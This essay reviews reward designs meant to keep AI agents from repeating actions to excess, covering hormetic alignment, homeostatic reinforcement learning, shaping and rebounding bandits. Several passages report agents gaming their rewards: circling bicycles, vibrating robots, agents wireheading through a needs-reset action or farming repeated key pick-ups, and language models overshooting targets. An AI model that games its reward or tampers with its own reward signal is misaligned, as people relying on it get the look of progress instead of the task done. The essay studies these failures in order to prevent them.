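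Adding a constant to the reward doesn't make the guarantee useful. Suppose the assistant has four chances to send a reminder and receives an extra 4 points at every step, whether it sends one or not. Another reminder now never lowers the running total, and the best plan is still to send two, which scores 7 + 16 = 23. Sending all four scores 2 + 16 = 18, or 78% of the best, so an assistant that sends two harmful reminders would still satisfy a 63% guarantee.

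### What the experiments on submodular rewards show

Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with standard reinforcement learning that rewarded each location as if the agent had been nowhere else. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests in Cameroon's Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary, the standard agent got stuck over an area with many nests and collected the same reward repeatedly, while the SubPO agent moved on and covered more ground. A simulated racing car and a four-legged robot, both rewarded for the area they covered, learned to stay still under the standard reward. With SubPO, the car drove round the track and the robot explored. These experiments clearly show the failure that a flat reward causes, although Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards could train the car by standard methods.

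They also found that policies given only the current state and the time often did about as well as policies given the history, and learned faster. One reason is that the time can substitute for the history when nothing happens by chance and every episode starts the same way. An assistant with a clock could learn to send reminders at steps 1 and 2 and then stop, without counting them.

But training may not find such a policy even if one exists. In a task with two rooms joined by a corridor, a policy with only a clock could in principle cover both rooms, but the trained one mostly explored one side. The policy that saw the history learned to explore the other room too. In the fruit task, where one move in ten was random, the policy with a memory also did slightly better.

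In all of these tasks, a repeated action can at worst waste time, so none of them tests whether an agent learns to stop when repetition does harm.

### Hormetic alignment

Hormesis is a pattern in which a low dose helps and a high dose harms. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version October 2025) proposes that designers use this pattern to limit the repeatable behaviour of AI systems. The value-loading problem is how to give an AI system human values, and which ones. The paper treats each repeatable action as a dose of a drug and simulates its effect on a person's mood.

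The simulation builds on opponent process theory, which calls the short good feeling after a pleasant experience the a-process and the longer bad one the b-process. One paperclip causes a little of each.

Six equations describe this. With the default settings, simpler symbols and time in minutes, they are:

| Equation | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| dD/dt = −D | The dose from each action, which passes on within minutes |
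| da/dt = D − 0.02a | A fast trace of recent actions, with a half-life of about 35 minutes |
| db/dt = 0.02a − 0.004b | A slow trace, which a feeds, with a half-life of about 173 minutes |
| dP/dt = a²/(1 + a²) − P | The pleasant effect |
| dU/dt = 3b²/(E² + b²) − U | The unpleasant effect |
| dH/dt = P − U − H | The resulting mood, in units called hedons |

The traces a and b work much like the decayed traces an agent can use to track its own actions. The fractions in the fourth and fifth equations are Hill curves, which pharmacologists use to relate the amount of a drug to its effect. They start near zero, rise and then level off. The pleasant effect reaches half its maximum of 1 when a = 1, and the unpleasant one reaches half its maximum of 3 when b = E. Henry and colleagues write E as EC50b. A larger E means the person can tolerate more repetition before it becomes unpleasant.

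The curves allow the net effect of an action to change sign as its rate rises, because the pleasant effect levels off while the unpleasant one is still climbing. If both effects were proportional to the traces, doubling the rate would double both the pleasure and the displeasure, and their difference would never change sign.

Henry and colleagues use the model to study how often an agent should act if it continues indefinitely (frequency analysis) and how many times it should act in one run (count analysis). In each case they look for the hormetic apex, where total benefit is highest, and the hormetic limit, where it has fallen back to zero.

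The limit lies beyond the reversal point. In the reminders example, the apex is two reminders, but the limit would allow four. Henry and colleagues intend the agent to aim for the apex and treat the gap between the apex and the limit as a safety margin. That is sensible, but the apex should then determine the reward, because an agent at the limit has used up all the benefit.

### The paperclip simulations

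In their first example, an office of ten people needs 0.015 paperclips a minute, or one every 67 minutes. At a steady rate of f a minute, the traces settle around a = 50f and b = 250f. Mood then settles at

H = (50f)²/(1 + (50f)²) − 3(250f)²/(E² + (250f)²)

Henry and colleagues adjusted E until the curve peaked at the rate the office needed. They report a best rate of about 0.015 and a limit of about 0.025, or one paperclip every 40 minutes. Both the preprint and the journal version give E as 9.2 for this example, but putting that value into the paper's formula gives a different result.

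| | E = 9.2, as printed | E = 12.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mood at 0.015 a minute | −0.067 | 0.109 |
| Best rate | 0.0060 | 0.0150 |
| Limit | 0.0088 | 0.0251 |

At the supposedly best rate, 0.015 a minute, the pleasant part is 0.36. With E = 9.2, the unpleasant part is 0.427, so that rate does more harm than good. With E = 12.4, the unpleasant part is 0.251, and the formula reproduces the published rates almost exactly. The formula uses average levels of a and b, but following each paperclip separately raises the limit for E = 9.2 only to about 0.010 a minute, still below 0.015.

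Both versions set E to 12.4 for the second example, where the office sometimes needs a batch of five paperclips, and Henry and colleagues report a best count of 5 and a limit of about 12. The preprint's code makes one paperclip every 50 minutes by default, or 0.02 a minute. At that spacing, E = 12.4 gives no limit, because the rate is below the sustainable 0.025 a minute and each further paperclip adds to the total. With E = 9.2, the total is about 14 after one paperclip, 34 after three, 39 after five, 29 after eight and almost exactly zero after twelve.

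The two values of E are probably swapped in the text, and the mistake also appears in the journal version. The published rates and counts look correct once the values are exchanged. But anyone who copied the printed settings into a real system would get a best rate less than half the intended one in the first case and no limit in the second.

The five paperclips in the second example are also spread out, arriving one every 50 minutes over more than three hours. If all five arrived at once, with E = 9.2, the pleasant effect would saturate and the total would be slightly below zero. The best count therefore depends heavily on the spacing, and an agent can't use "five" as a rule without knowing the interval.

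The total also depends on how long the simulation runs. Because the pleasant effect comes first, stopping early leaves out much of the harm. For the run of twelve paperclips, the total is about 90 when the agent makes the last one, and it falls to zero only as the slow b-process plays out. Henry and colleagues point out that any finite simulation therefore overstates the benefit.

The penalty stops growing once the excess is large. The unpleasant effect levels off at 3 and the pleasant one at 1, so mood can't settle below −2. One paperclip a minute gives a mood of −1.99, and a thousand a minute give −2.00. If the agent also received 0.01 for each paperclip from another part of its reward, that bonus would outweigh the penalty at any rate above 200 a minute. This is awkward for a method that Henry and colleagues present as a solution to the paperclip maximiser, the thought experiment in which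 an AI turns all matter into paperclips. With the straight line they use to introduce marginal utility, the penalty would keep growing.

In an appendix to the preprint, Henry and colleagues warn that a few settings make the behaviour beneficial again at extremely high rates, and that others never turn negative. They recommend excluding all such settings from any system that uses the method.

### Where would the numbers come from?

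The simulations can't show that 0.015 is a good rate for making paperclips, because Henry and colleagues chose E to produce that answer, as they openly acknowledge. The example shows that a person can encode a limit in the model, which is a reasonable first step, but not that the model can discover one.

Even a correct best rate doesn't determine the limit. Suppose the pleasant effect reaches half strength at a = 0.5 instead of a = 1, and E is 13. The best rate is still 0.015, but the limit moves from 0.025 to about 0.035. Choosing between the two limits would require measuring how people feel when there are too many paperclips or reminders. Henry and colleagues suggest brain imaging and ecological momentary assessment, in which people report their mood several times a day as they go about their lives, but they acknowledge that little research has measured how quickly emotional responses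 fade. In the meantime, they propose starting with a reduced limit and raising it as trust in the model grows.

Human pleasure is also a doubtful stand-in for the value of a paperclip, because the cost and clutter of a surplus paperclip don't fade in a few hours. In the model, b falls to a tenth of its level in about ten hours. After a night's rest, a new batch of five would be worth almost as much as the first, even if the first five were still in a drawer. At 0.015 a minute, the office would receive nearly 8,000 paperclips a year, and the equations don't track whether anyone uses them. A reward based on the current stock and a target level would fit the office's needs better.

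Henry and colleagues accept that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters. They propose adding social, economic, legal and ethical considerations, and running separate simulations for emotions that are hard to compare, such as anxiety and satisfaction. The agent would then obey the smallest of the resulting limits. This would be more cautious, though each added dimension needs its own measurements. They also recognise the danger of wireheading, in which an agent told to maximise pleasure stimulates people's brains directly. They call for a better understanding of how an agent's actions affect emotions, but don't yet have a solution.

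The proposal fits some actions better than others. A notification that is briefly welcome and then leaves a person slightly more irritable resembles an a-process followed by a b-process, but a redundant file search doesn't.

### A database of behaviours

Measuring every possible action would be impractical, so Henry and colleagues propose a database that starts with a few behaviours, such as making paperclips, whose settings people have chosen. When the agent considers a new action, it looks for similar behaviours in the database and estimates the settings from them. If it finds none, it asks a person. It then simulates the action, works out the apex and limit, and stores the settings. It picks the action with the best combination of apex and limit. The simulation can run as a wrapper around an existing AI system and restrict that system's outputs without retraining it.

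To keep the database manageable, they suggest varying only E, which moves the limit, and k_H, the rate at which mood returns to normal (1 in the equations above). In the steady-state formula, k_H divides the whole expression, so it changes the height of the curve without moving the point where it crosses zero. Two behaviours could therefore have the same limit while one has much larger benefits and harms.

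The method's weak point is measuring similarity. A reminder to take a pill and a reminder to buy a new brand of pill may look alike to software, but people will tolerate far more of the first. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail to separate behaviours that differ only in context, and may place unfamiliar ones badly. They propose that the agent raise an error and ask for human help when an action is clearly unlike anything in the database, though they say it is hard to decide how different the action must be. An unfamiliar action might trigger that check, but an advertisement disguised as a pill reminder would not.

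The algorithm also has to carry recent history from one decision to the next. The database stores how quickly each behaviour's effects fade, but the current levels of a and b depend on what the agent has just done. Henry and colleagues' count analysis covers only the first run of paperclips, so it doesn't show how many to make after a short break. An implementation could work this out by keeping the traces running between batches instead of restarting the simulation from zero.

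In these studies, Henry and colleagues solved the equations for different rates and counts, and a person read off the results. No agent learned or acted. They cite their earlier "allostatic regulator" as an example of the idea in use. It is a wrapper for recommendation systems that limits polarising or harmful content according to what a user has recently viewed. It worked in simulations, but they say it still needs trials with people. They suggest testing an acting agent with Voyager, a system based on a language model that plays Minecraft and builds a library of simple, repeatable skills. Each skill could have its own best rate and limit. Such a test could show whether an agent stays within the limits while pursuing another goal, but setting the limits would still require data from people.

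## Does rewarding an agent for keeping its needs at target levels prevent excess?

Rewarding a paperclip machine for the office's stock, rather than for a simulated mood, resembles what animals do when they hold their temperature and water close to set levels, which biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin proposed a theory of reward based on homeostasis in 2011 and developed it further in 2014. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, restate it. Each need has a target level, and the drive D is a single number that measures how far the needs are from their targets. It is zero when every need is at its target and grows with distance in either direction. The reward for a step is the fall in the drive:

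reward = D before the step − D after the step

Suppose the office wants five paperclips, has none, and the drive is (5 − stock)², so it starts at 25.

| Paperclip | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Second | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Third | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sixth | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Seventh | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Repeating the action lowers the drive until the stock reaches its target, then raises it. The reward falls by 2 with each paperclip and turns negative at the sixth, even though the designer wrote no rule about repetition. The agent doesn't need to count its past actions as long as its state includes the stock. If someone takes two of the five paperclips, the drive rises to 4, and the next two paperclips earn 3 and 1 again. The reward recovers because the need has returned, not because time has passed, as it should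 for satiation.

A large action can overshoot the target and still earn a positive reward. If the machine makes a box of eight paperclips at once, the drive falls from 25 to 9 and the machine receives 16, even though the last three paperclips only did harm. It would earn 25 in total by making five paperclips one at a time. But if it can only make boxes of eight, it will still make one box, because eight is closer to five than zero is.

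The way the drive combines several needs also matters. Yoshida and colleagues give the general form as

D = (Σ |target − level|^m)^(1/n)

where the sum runs over the needs, and the designer chooses m and n. With m = n = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of water and 4 short of food has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. Drinking 3 units lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. Without the hunger, the same drink would lower the drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. Yoshida and colleagues report that needs do compete like this in animals. It would be a strange feature in an assistant, since a pill reminder is no less useful to someone who also needs a taxi. Setting n to 1 removes the effect, because each need then adds its own term to the drive, as in the paperclip example.

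The agent's needs also have to change while it rests. In Keramati and Gutkin's original version, they stay fixed when the agent does nothing, so it can reach its targets once and then stop forever. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out this limitation and lets the needs drift continuously, whether or not the agent acts, so the agent has to keep returning to actions it has used before. The fixed version would work for a task done once, such as making a single batch of paperclips, but not for one that recurs, such as taking a daily pill.

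### What do these rewards add up to?

With the drive at successive steps written as D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The last drive, D_T, appears only once. Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …) − γ^(T−1) D_T

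where the bracket ends with the drive just before the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because most of it folds away. For the first five paperclips with γ = 0.9, the rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 have a discounted sum of about 22.2. The formula gives the same number, as 25 minus 2.8 for the drive that remained along the way.

Since the drive can't be negative, the return can't exceed D₀, the agent's need at the start. This holds for every policy and any number of repetitions.

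Because D₀ is fixed before the agent acts, maximising the return means making the later drives small, the earlier the better. Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that maximising these rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted deviations from the target. Yoshida and colleagues note that the proof requires discounting. Without it (γ = 1), the formula's middle term vanishes and the return is D₀ − D_T. The agent could then leave a person hungry all day, serve dinner just before the episode ends, and get the same return as if it had fed them on time.

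When γ is close to 1, a temporary excess reduces the total reward very little. Suppose the stock is at its target of five, jumps to ten for one step and then returns. The rewards are −25 and +25. With γ = 0.99 their discounted sum is −0.25, so the agent benefits from the excess if it adds more than 0.25 to the rest of the reward. If people suffer for as long as the excess lasts, the designer can instead subtract the full drive D from the reward at every step. Used alone, this penalty ranks policies the same way over a long run, but with γ = 0.99 it gives the excess 100 times as much weight relative to the rest of the reward.

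The agent may also overshoot on purpose, and sometimes it should. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell regularly comes before cold. The simulated animal learns to shiver at the bell, which raises its temperature in advance and offsets the cold. A paperclip machine could likewise learn to stock seven before a busy day.

### Can the agent earn reward by going round in circles?

Designers often add extra rewards for progress because an agent is unlikely to reach the final goal by chance. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes two examples of how this can go wrong. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal was rewarded for moving closer but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate, touching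 it as often as possible.

Their remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and pays an extra reward of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A rider gains potential by moving towards the goal and loses it by moving away, so circling no longer accumulates reward. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward based on these changes in potential leaves the best policy unchanged.

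If the potential is the negative of the drive, homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

D before − D after = (D before − γ × D after) − (1 − γ) × D after

The bracketed term is exactly potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The other term is a small penalty on whatever drive is left. All the incentive to stay near the target comes from this penalty, which is why that incentive disappears when γ = 1.

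The result rules out an unlimited return from a cycle, but a cycle can still have a positive return. Suppose the stock is four, one short of the target. The machine adds a paperclip for a reward of 1, removes it for −1, and repeats. With γ = 0.9, each round has a small positive value because the loss comes after the gain and is discounted more. Continuing forever gives a return of about 0.53, which is better than doing nothing but worse than the return of 1 from adding the paperclip and leaving it there.

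A small change to the reward removes this protection. If the designer rewards falls in the drive but ignores rises, every paperclip added in the cycle earns 1 again, and the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the cycle, as in the bicycle example. The cap also applies only to the homeostatic part of the reward, so the agent can still exploit a flat bonus added alongside it. If the needs reset in every training episode, the agent can be rewarded for relieving them again each time. The drive also doesn't protect anything it leaves out. For example, the paperclip cycle wastes wire and wears out the machine, but neither affects the stock level.

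The cap limits how much reward a policy can earn, but it doesn't guarantee that a learning method will find the best policy, which matters a lot in practice.

### Why several bounded objectives?

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued for building AI systems around several homeostatic objectives at once. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) summarises the case that living things don't maximise food or warmth, because too much of either harms what it was supposed to serve, and that an agent with a homeostatic goal has a point at which it has done enough. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) adds Pihlakas's safety argument that bounding each objective lowers its stakes and so weakens the incentive for extreme action.

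He distinguishes homeostasis from diminishing returns. Homeostasis applies to bounded end goals, where more eventually becomes harmful. Diminishing returns apply to unbounded instrumental objectives, such as money, which are useful for getting something else. Another unit always helps, though by less each time. Homeostasis resembles a reward that falls in a straight line past zero, while diminishing returns resemble one that halves each time and so stays positive.

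Diminishing returns give an agent a reason to spread its effort. Suppose it has ten units to divide between two objectives. If the reward is the plain sum, putting all ten into one objective is as good as splitting them. If each objective is worth the square root of its units, putting all ten into one gives 3.2, while splitting them evenly gives 4.5. Squared distances from a target have a similar effect. If two needs are each 4 units below target and the agent has 4 units to allocate, filling one need leaves a drive of 16, while giving each need 2 units leaves a drive of 8.

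A target doesn't limit how hard an agent works to hit it. An agent that must keep a room at exactly 20°C might brick up the windows and lock the door, because each measure makes 20°C slightly more certain. Adding other targets, such as fresh air or people's freedom to leave, helps if these measures would move the agent away from them. Several targets are therefore better than one, but much of the original difficulty remains, because the designer still has to think of the targets that an extreme measure would violate.

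### Do language models respect targets?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models behave sensibly when a task has bounded or diminishing objectives. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple text tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each model and task. At every step the model received the current numbers and its last reward, and replied with the amounts to consume. The rewards fell when a quantity overshot its target. Because the rewards appeared only as text in the conversation and were not used for training, the tests show how existing models respond to homeostatic rewards, not what training on such rewards would produce.

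Both models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity at its target despite random changes to it. Problems started when there were two quantities, even though these were independent and a model could correct each in turn. In some trials a model did so to the end, but in others it managed both for a while and then kept consuming one of them far past its target.

In the most extreme excerpt, GPT-4o mini was 298 units over the target for the second quantity at step 29. It consumed another 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount by 5 each time, apart from a few interruptions. At step 99 it consumed 325 units and ended 10,984 over the target. The random changes in the excerpt never exceeded 7 units a step, so the model wasn't compensating for anything. In another trial, the model did well for about 40 steps, then took 3 or 4 units at almost every step and finished 227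 units over the target.

A separate task had two unbounded objectives with diminishing returns and a cap on total consumption per step. Claude 3.5 Haiku split its consumption evenly at step 4, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first objective, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance mattered improved results notably but didn't solve the problem. Even with that hint, GPT-4o mini began with a five-five split but was putting everything into one objective by step 6.

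In the fourth task, the models harvested a resource that regrows, and excess wasn't the only failure. One model took too much and slowed the regrowth, although it never exhausted the supply. The other let the resource reach its maximum and then took too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose print excerpts from failed runs rather than total scores, so the paper shows that these failures happen but not how often. In their post, Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averaging over trials would hide the failures, because they begin at different steps and can affect either objective. That is a good reason to print individual runs, but counting the failed runs would also have avoided this problem.

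They suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximising, have learned to add objectives up linearly, or drift into erratic behaviour during long repetitive tasks. None of these explanations has been tested yet. The 15, 20, 25 sequence looks more like continuing a number series than like maximising, since a maximiser could have jumped straight to a large number. Hiding the model's earlier replies while keeping the current levels visible would help to distinguish the two. Until someone does this, there isn't enough evidence to claim that such models are single-minded maximisers underneath. Newer models may also behave differently. But the tests do show that a model can keep going even when it is shown both the target and the worsening reward.

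### What if the agent can reset its own needs?

In the preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents directly on a homeostatic reward to find out whether the cap on the return protects this reward from exploitation. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less if it takes longer.

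The agent also has three needs, which range from 0 to 1, start at 0.5 and grow a little at every step. The need to explore falls by 0.1 whenever the agent gets a view it hasn't yet had in that episode. Picking up an object reduces the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door reduces the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, which is the most that any policy can earn by reducing it in an episode. Each need has a target of zero and can't go below it, so an unnecessary pick-up earns nothing but isn't penalized. The experiments therefore test repetition and tampering, but not harm from overshooting.

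In some runs, Metoyer made an otherwise useless seventh action reset all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately earns a reward of 0.75. Researchers use the term "wireheading" for an agent tampering with its own reward like this.

The agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Each training run used a different random seed and lasted two million steps. With the reset available, 2 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 trained on the same seeds without it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 agents learned with the reset and 20 of 20 learned without it.

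The reward itself doesn't favour this outcome. An episode that never reaches the goal earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out routes to the goal on 200 layouts per task. With the reset, on the best of the routes he checked, the agent pressed it once or twice and then reached the goal, for a return of at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained DoorKey agents collected about 0.7.

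### Why did the agents fail when the best policy solves the task?

The trained agents chose actions almost at random and did not overuse the reset. In the main setting, they pressed it on about 6% of steps, compared with the 14% expected from choosing evenly among seven actions. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes.

Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already met the agent's needs too well. An agent choosing evenly among its actions presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, so its needs never have time to grow. At the slower growth rate used in the experiments, the formula for the return implies that such an agent should collect roughly 0.7 of the possible 0.75. It can gain almost nothing more by relieving its needs, and it mostly learns from the reward when to press. Reaching the goal would more than double its return, but a random agent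 seldom gets there.

PPO may make this worse because it usually rescales the results within each batch of experience to a common size. Frequent small reliefs then determine how much weight the learner gives the occasional success. Metoyer couldn't isolate this effect because, without the rescaling, PPO failed to learn the task even when the agent had no needs and there was no reset.

The training logs fit this explanation but don't prove it. Half of the agents had reached the goal by about step 27,000, and only one of the 80 never reached it. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before declining. Most had found the goal by luck and never learned to repeat it. Metoyer calls the explanation a hypothesis. He used one learning method with nearly fixed settings, so an agent that explored differently might avoid this failure.

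In the main setting, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 seeds. Adding the needs raised this to all 20, but adding the reset as well cut it to 1. Homeostasis contributed little to the improvement from the needs, though. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast, so the benefit apparently came from the one-off rewards for the key and the door.

A charge for each press restored the task.

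| Cost per press | Seeds that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 discourages an action that gives a reward of 0.75 on the first press because an agent that solves the task gets most of that relief anyway, from the key and the door, and pressing only makes it come sooner. A myopic agent, which considers only the next reward, would still press. On a smaller grid where Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly, having the reset was worth only 0.012, and a penalty just above 0.011 was enough to make the best policy stop using it.

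The charge also makes random behaviour less comfortable. With γ = 0.99, pressing the reset on one step in seven lowers discounted return by about 0.14 if the charge is 0.01, and by about 1.4 if it is 0.1. The lower charge leaves a random agent with most of its relief, while the higher one takes away about twice the most that relief can add. This would explain the sharp change in results between the two charges, though Metoyer tested nothing in between. He had predicted that only 3 of 20 seeds would solve the task at 0.1. The charge didn't remove the problem entirely, since learning was slower than without the reset and 7 of the 20 agents still pressed it at least once per episode on average.

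For an assistant, the equivalent of the reset might be a button that marks a task as done. If the assistant's drive falls whenever the task list gets shorter, it can satisfy the drive by pressing the button, even if nobody has taken a pill. A penalty for pressing the button helps only if the designer knows the button exists. It is safer to take the reading from something the assistant can't write to, such as the pill dispenser.

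### Repeated pick-ups

Agents can also exploit the needs without a reset, by dropping the key and picking it up again each time the need to grasp grows back. Metoyer calls this farming. In DoorKey with PPO's usual rescaling, farming was more common when needs grew faster. No agents farmed when a need took 160 steps or more to grow from empty to full, but 4 of 20 did when it took 60 steps, 9 of 20 when it took 40, and 18 of 20 when it took 30.

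The farming agents kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs stayed near their maximum. With the fastest growth, their total relief was negative, between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. An agent that solves the task does far better, but one that does nothing lets every need reach 1, which gives 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. Farming is therefore better than doing nothing, and a learner that improves in small steps could plausibly reach it and get stuck.

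Metoyer suggested instead that agents settle into farming before they first find the goal. He tested this by starting agents in the goal room early in training, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without that change. Turning off the rescaling eliminated farming in DoorKey, but it also stopped agents with only the task reward from learning anything. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly for a while, and then nearly all of them stopped. The cause of farming remains unclear, but farming doesn't seem inevitable when needs return.

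One comparison does favour the capped homeostatic reward. With the rescaling off, Metoyer tried a flat bonus that gave the same reward for every repeated event. All 20 agents farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups and a bonus total of 77 per episode. No agent farmed the homeostatic reward under the same setting. The cap removed the incentive to farm, though it couldn't make the learner find the best policy.

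The experiments used small grid worlds and one learning method. The training code also missed door events during each environment's first episode, and the effect on the results is unknown. But Metoyer registered his predictions before each main round and reported that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the surprising results easier to trust.

### Agents whose own reward habituates

In a homeostatic reward, relief loses value because a need has been met. A reward can also fall because the agent has come to expect it. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), asked why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want, when both habits make them less happy. They gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

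reward = w₁ × objective + w₂ × expectation + w₃ × comparison

The objective part is the ordinary task reward. The expectation part is the task reward minus the agent's current estimate of the action's value. If an action gives a reward of 5, this part is 5 when the estimate is 0 and 1 once the estimate has risen to 4. The comparison part depends on how the reward compares with an aspiration level, the amount the agent is aiming for. If the aspiration level is 8, a reward of 5 counts as a disappointment.

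Dubey and colleagues searched for the reward weights that earned a Q-learning agent the most task reward over its lifetime. Agents whose reward also included comparison and expectations learned faster and significantly outperformed agents with only the task reward in a wide range of environments. Comparison made agents try other actions instead of settling for an adequate one. Expectations helped most where rewards were rare or changed over time.

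The agents did better at the task but were less happy, in the paper's terms. When their aspirations rose too high, they also performed worse. When many options were nearly equal, they stayed dissatisfied without any benefit. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may help explain overconsumption in people. A reward that habituates can therefore make an agent tire of one action yet seek more overall.

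This kind of habituation is also a poor limit on repetition, because the expectation part of the reward falls as an outcome becomes predictable, whether or not the outcome still matters to anyone. A daily insulin reminder that works every time would lose that part of its reward, while an unfamiliar message that happened to get a response would earn extra.

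## When should an agent rest an action and return to it?

If an action loses value with use and regains it with rest, the agent has to decide how long to wait before using it again. The agent can misjudge the wait even when its reward matches the real value of every use.

Researchers usually study such choices as a multi-armed bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning named after slot machines. At each step the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. It doesn't know in advance how good the arms are, so it has to divide its time between trying unfamiliar arms and using the one that has done best so far.

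The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward the best policy would have earned minus the total the agent earned. In the standard problem, an arm's average reward never changes, so the best policy always picks the same arm. If one message gets a reply 10% of the time and another 6%, sending the worse one 1,000 times gives an expected regret of 40 replies. An agent whose regret grows in proportion to time never stops making the same mistake, but if regret grows more slowly, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

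When rewards depend on past use, the best policy is usually a schedule rather than a single arm.

### How often should the assistant send a reminder?

Suppose a reminder is worth 5 − 3z, where z is a trace of past reminders that decays by half each step. Resting is worth 0. If the assistant sends a reminder at every step, z climbs to 2 and each reminder is worth −1.

If it sends one every second step, z settles at a level that one use followed by one rest leaves unchanged:

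z = 0.5 × (0.5z + 1), so z = 2/3

Each reminder is then worth 3, an average of 1.5 per step. With two rests between reminders, z = 0.25 × (0.5z + 1), which gives z = 2/7. This raises the value of each reminder to about 4.14 but lowers the average to 1.38 per step.

A myopic agent sends a reminder whenever its immediate value is above zero. The first three reminders are worth 5, 2 and 0.5. A fourth would be worth −0.25, so the agent rests once and then resumes sending them. It settles into a cycle of two reminders and one rest.

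| Long-run schedule | Value of each reminder | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | −1 | −1 |
| Two reminders, one rest (myopic) | 2.43, then 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Every second step | 3 | 1.5 |
| Every third step | 4.14 | 1.38 |

The myopic agent never sends a reminder with negative immediate value, yet it earns 30% less than it could because it ignores the effect on later reminders. Each reminder lowers the value of a reminder sent one step later by 3, and this effect halves with each further step. Suppose an agent that sends a reminder every second step considers adding one during a rest. The extra reminder is worth 1 immediately, but it lowers the value of the next reminder by 3 and the one after that by 0.75. Over all later reminders, these reductions add up to 4, so sending the extra one loses 3 points overall.

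The reward is correct here. An agent that maximised the long-run sum of these rewards would send a reminder every second step, and no other schedule has a higher average. The best rule is to send a reminder only when its immediate value is at least 2.75, and adding a penalty for each reminder could make even a myopic agent follow this rule. The agent doesn't need to look far ahead, because even with a discount factor of 0.5, the extra reminder gains 1 immediately but reduces later value by 1.6.

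Myopia does much more harm when recovery is slow. If 90% of the trace remains after each step, the myopic agent eventually sends a reminder every fifth step, just as a reminder's value becomes positive, and averages only 0.04 per step. Sending one every tenth step would average 0.32.

### Rebounding bandits

In the rebounding bandits of Leqi and colleagues, each arm's satiation is its decayed trace multiplied by the fraction that survives each step (its retention), with random noise added at every step. The reward for using the arm is

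reward = base reward − influence × satiation

The reminder fits this model with a base reward of 5, a retention of 0.5 and an influence of 6. The influence is 6 rather than 3 because the effect of each use has already halved by the time it first changes the reward.

An agent in a standard bandit must use some arm at every step, so only the differences between the arms' rewards matter, and a negative reward has no special meaning. Leqi and colleagues point out that a designer can add an arm for making no recommendation, with a reward of 0. A negative reward then means the recommendation is worse than making none.

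The greedy policy, which picks the arm with the highest immediate reward at every step, is provably optimal if all arms have the same base reward, retention and influence and there is no noise. Under those conditions, it rotates through the arms. With two equally useful reminders that tire the person separately, it alternates between them and earns 3 at every step. But the proof doesn't cover a choice between reminding and resting, because those arms differ. It also assumes that the agent must do something. If both reminders had a base reward of 1, rotating would still be the best way to use them, but each would be worth −1, so sending none would be better.

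When the arms differ, the agent has to plan, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In a test with five arms, computing the best plan for 30 steps took 1,610 seconds. Leqi and colleagues also tried planning one block of steps at a time, carrying out each block before planning the next. With blocks of up to 15 steps, this took under 2 seconds and earned a similar total reward.

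Longer blocks aren't always better, though. In the reminder example, planning one step at a time is myopic and averages 1.05. Planning two steps at a time reaches the best average, 1.5, but three steps at a time gives only 1.34. Each plan leaves out whatever happens after its block ends, so it tends to crowd reminders into the last steps. Planning again after every step might help, but Leqi and colleagues leave that for future work.

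### How can the agent learn the rate of recovery?

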